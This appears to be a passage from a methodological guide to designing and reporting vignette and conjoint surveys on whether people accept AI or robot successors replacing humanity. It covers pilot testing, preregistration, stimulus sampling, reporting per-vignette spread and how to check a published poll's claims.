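Readers add details of their own, so researchers should test every text on a few people before the main study. The most useful question is an open one, such as "Please describe the beings you pictured and how they came to replace humanity." It should come right after the text, before readers see any rating scales that might suggest an answer. Someone who doesn't know which text each reader saw can then sort the answers by whether the reader pictured one being or many, whether it had a face, and whether there was a war.

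About 25 readers per text are enough to catch common misunderstandings. If one in five readers imagines a war that the text doesn't mention, at least one of the 25 is almost certain to describe it. If only one in twenty imagines it, the chance is about 72 percent. Each person can read two or three short texts and describe what they pictured after each, so the texts don't need separate groups of readers.

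Pilots can also reveal problems with the questionnaire. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports an informal trial with four graduate students and then four formal pilots of 25 people each. The researchers raised the payment from $3 to $4 because most people needed 16 to 24 minutes to finish the survey, rather than the expected 10 to 15. They also removed a new attention check that had slowed participants down and made them like the survey less. A study of successors that adds questions on comprehension, belief and danger could easily have the same problems.

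A language model could help pilot the survey by finding ambiguous sentences, but it is a poor way to estimate σ<sub>s</sub> or how many people would accept replacement, and it is not a good substitute for asking people what they picture. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) compared models' answers with people's answers in an experiment on how accurate people judge information to be. The models reproduced the direction of several effects but not consistently their size.

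### Fix the analysis and include something that should work

Researchers should preregister the study by publishing the final texts and the planned analysis before collecting the main data. Otherwise they can easily drop a robot text afterwards because it "didn't work". *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* treats the choice of examples as one of the decisions that can let researchers find significant effects almost anywhere. Drawing texts at random from those that passed the pilot makes such selection harder. If a text fails the pilot, researchers should discard it before they see any verdicts on it.

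The plan should also state which verdict question counts, what happens to "not sure" answers and how the analysis handles the texts. A mixed model, the usual statistical tool here, treats each answer as a sum:

verdict = overall average + effect of the kind + deviation of the text + deviation of the person and error.

When each person reads one text and every text has the same number of readers, a simpler method gives practically the same result. The researcher averages the responses to each text and compares the ten robot averages with the ten software averages, as if the study had 20 participants.

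Language models can help at this stage without replacing human respondents. Ben-Michael and Branson have a model predict the response to each text, then use the real answers to correct the predictions. In large samples, this doesn't bias the estimate even if the predictions are bad, and it makes the estimate more precise if they are any good.

If a study finds no difference between robots and software, readers will wonder whether it could have detected one. The study should therefore include a condition known to change answers, as Hou and colleagues did with their warning texts. No manipulation is yet known to change judgments about replacement, but Schubert and colleagues' utopia version strongly changed judgments about human extinction. A researcher could give some respondents the original comparison and others the utopia version. If the two groups' answers don't differ, respondents are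 probably not reading carefully.

But a study that detects such a large effect could still miss a modest effect of the body. The plan should name the largest difference that would be too small to matter, say 0.3 points. With ten texts and 500 people per kind, even an observed difference of zero would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.43 to 0.43. That interval includes differences larger than 0.3 points, so the researcher couldn't yet rule out a difference that matters.

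### One vignette each, several each, or a table of features

So far each respondent has read one vignette, which is an expensive design. The alternatives are to show each respondent several vignettes or to run a conjoint experiment.

| | One vignette each | Several vignettes each | Conjoint experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People needed for about 4,000 responses | 4,000 | 500, with eight vignettes each | About 310, with 13 choices each |
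| Order effects | None between vignettes | Earlier vignettes can change later answers | Earlier choices can change later ones, and the features that vary are obvious |
| Realism | A single story, with room for detail | Stories, but the repetition is artificial | A table, unlike most accounts of the future |
| Best suited to | Estimating how many people accept a depiction | Finding out who changes sides | Comparing the influence of many features |

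Asking each person to rate several vignettes produces many ratings from relatively few people. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) describes four surveys in Germany and the United States, each with 535 to 562 people who rated eight vignettes apiece, for about 4,300 to 4,400 ratings per survey. But we learn less about the public from repeated answers by one person than from the same number of answers by different people. The ratings can also be spread over too many vignettes. One of the surveys used 1,024, so each got only about four ratings, too few to show how any single vignette performed.

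Researchers can reduce the number of vignettes by testing only some combinations of features. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) used this method in its vignette experiment, so the effect of one feature could get mixed up with the joint effect of two others. The researchers accepted this, and it was harmless because they did not study joint effects. A study of successors should probably examine them, since having a body may affect judgments only when the successor can feel.

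Showing each person several vignettes has a statistical advantage, because people serve as their own comparison. This design works best if different people read different texts. In an example from Judd and colleagues, 30 participants who each respond 15 times could all see the same 15 items, or each could see their own 15, for 450 in total. The second option has more statistical power, with no extra work for participants. If 450 items are too many, three groups of ten people could each see a different set of 15. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* warns that giving everyone many items tires them and may spoil their answers.

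Respondents who read several versions of a story learn what the study is about. Someone who rejects replacement by software and then reads the same story about robots may guess that the body is supposed to matter. Judd and colleagues mention both this kind of suspicion and the effects of order. Randomizing the order balances these effects across texts but doesn't remove them, so researchers should also analyze everyone's first answer separately. With 500 people, the first answers amount to a small study with one vignette per person, and no additional respondents are needed.

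Conjoint experiments vary many features at once, but they can still depend on a single wording for each level of a feature. In Ladak and colleagues' experiment, every participant who saw a human-like body read the same phrase, "human-like physical body". The experiment averaged over differences in emotion, language and purpose, but not over different ways of describing the body. A conjoint study of replacement should use several phrases for each level, such as "a body like a person's" and "two arms, two legs and a face", and treat them as a sample too.

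Showing each respondent one vignette is best for a poll that will report how many people accept replacement, because it comes closest to how people hear about such a future. A study of why people accept or reject replacement gets more information for the money by showing each respondent several vignettes. A conjoint experiment makes most sense early on, to find out which features to test in their own vignettes.

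### Report the spread as well as the average

Simonsohn shows that an average across photographs can hide large effects for the individual people in them. In a published experiment, undergraduates chose partners for a task from photographs of people in confident or constrained poses. On average, the pose made almost no difference for Black partners, whom participants chose 23 percent of the time in one pose and 22 percent in the other. But participants chose one of these men 47 percent of the time in the constrained pose and 13 percent in the confident one, and the pose had a significant effect for about half of the Black partners. Ignoring direction, the pose changed a Black partner's chance of being chosen by an average of 12.7 percentage points, slightly more than for White partners.

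Researchers should therefore publish the result for every depiction. Simonsohn proposes a stimulus plot, which shows the average for each example, the difference between its two versions and the spread to expect from chance alone. Readers need the expected spread because chance can produce large gaps between depictions. If exactly 40 percent of the public would accept replacement under each of ten robot texts, and 50 people read each one, the highest and lowest results would still typically be a little over 20 points apart, for instance 30 and 52 percent. A newspaper could present this as proof that one text wins a majority and another fails badly. With 500 readers per text, the gap due to chance would shrink to about 7 points.

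A text that produces an unusually large effect deserves a closer look. In another experiment that Simonsohn reanalyzed, people judged whether it was acceptable to reveal someone's secret about something they had done either intentionally or unintentionally. The largest effect among 20 scenarios came from one about a man who had cut himself, either to deal with emotional pain or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that people wanted to get him help rather than punish him. If one robot text produces far more acceptance than the rest, it may also contain something unrelated to robots, such as a promise to protect whales.

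When people see several depictions, researchers can also report how many reverse their judgment between them. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) use simulated data to demonstrate that group averages can show a pattern that no individual participant shows. Many people can also reverse their judgments while the averages hardly change. In this invented example, 100 people each judge one robot text and one software text.

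| | Software acceptable | Software unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Robots acceptable** | 25 people | 15 people |
| **Robots unacceptable** | 10 people | 50 people |

Forty people accept robots and 35 accept software, a difference of five points. But 25 people give different verdicts on the two, with 15 accepting only robots and 10 accepting only software. Reporting only the five-point difference would make verdicts look much steadier than they are.

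Some of these people would have changed sides anyway, because they were unsure or clicked carelessly. To find out how many, the researcher can have a separate group judge two texts that both describe robots. If 22 out of 100 people in that group change sides, the move from robots to software explains very little of the switching. If only 5 do, it explains most of it.

"Not sure" answers need their own column for every depiction. A strange description may leave people undecided who would otherwise have accepted replacement, without making anybody reject it. If the researcher drops the undecided answers, opposition will seem to have risen.

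### Checking a published poll

The textbook chapter *Sampling* warns about general statements in the titles of research papers, because they imply that a result holds for everyone and leave out what the researchers tested. The headline "60% reject AI successors" would have both problems.

Suppose the article underneath reports that a polling firm had 1,000 adults read one paragraph about software that runs in a desert data center after humanity is gone. The firm then asked them whether this future was acceptable, and 450 said no, 300 said yes and 250 were not sure.

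| Question to ask | Answer for this poll | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| What did people see? | Software in a data center | The poll shows nothing about robots or uploaded humans |
| How many examples were there? | One | Nobody can tell how much another text would change the figure |
| What was the verdict about? | Whether the future is "acceptable" | People may object to how humanity ended, which the paragraph left open |
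| What happened to undecided answers? | The firm dropped them | 450 out of 750 is 60 percent, but 450 out of 1,000 is 45 percent |
| What was the comparison? | None | The objection may be to any end of humanity |
| Did people believe the description? | The firm did not ask | Readers may have judged machines without feelings, whatever the text said |
| Did the firm fix the text and the analysis in advance? | It does not say | It may have tried other texts and published the most striking result |

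The easiest test is to replace the general term in the headline with the actual example. Wells and Windschitl did something similar when they e-mailed psychologists a fictional study in which people on the street gave directions to a man more often than to a woman, and asked whether it showed an effect of gender. When the description mentioned only "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice", fewer than 15 percent of faculty members objected that the study had used just one of each. When it named them as Frank Miller and Judy Tendore, 63 percent did. The headline "60% reject a data center in the desert" would make it just as plain that the poll used only one example.

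The margin of error in the article accounts only for which people were surveyed, not which paragraph they read. For a rejection rate of 60 percent among 750 people, it is about 3.5 points either way. If other paragraphs about software would typically give results 10 points higher or lower, the real margin for software in general is about 20 points either way, and rejection could be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent. A firm that used only one paragraph can't calculate this wider margin from its own data.

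An accurate headline would be less exciting: "45% call replacement by software in a data center unacceptable, 30% accept it and 25% are unsure".
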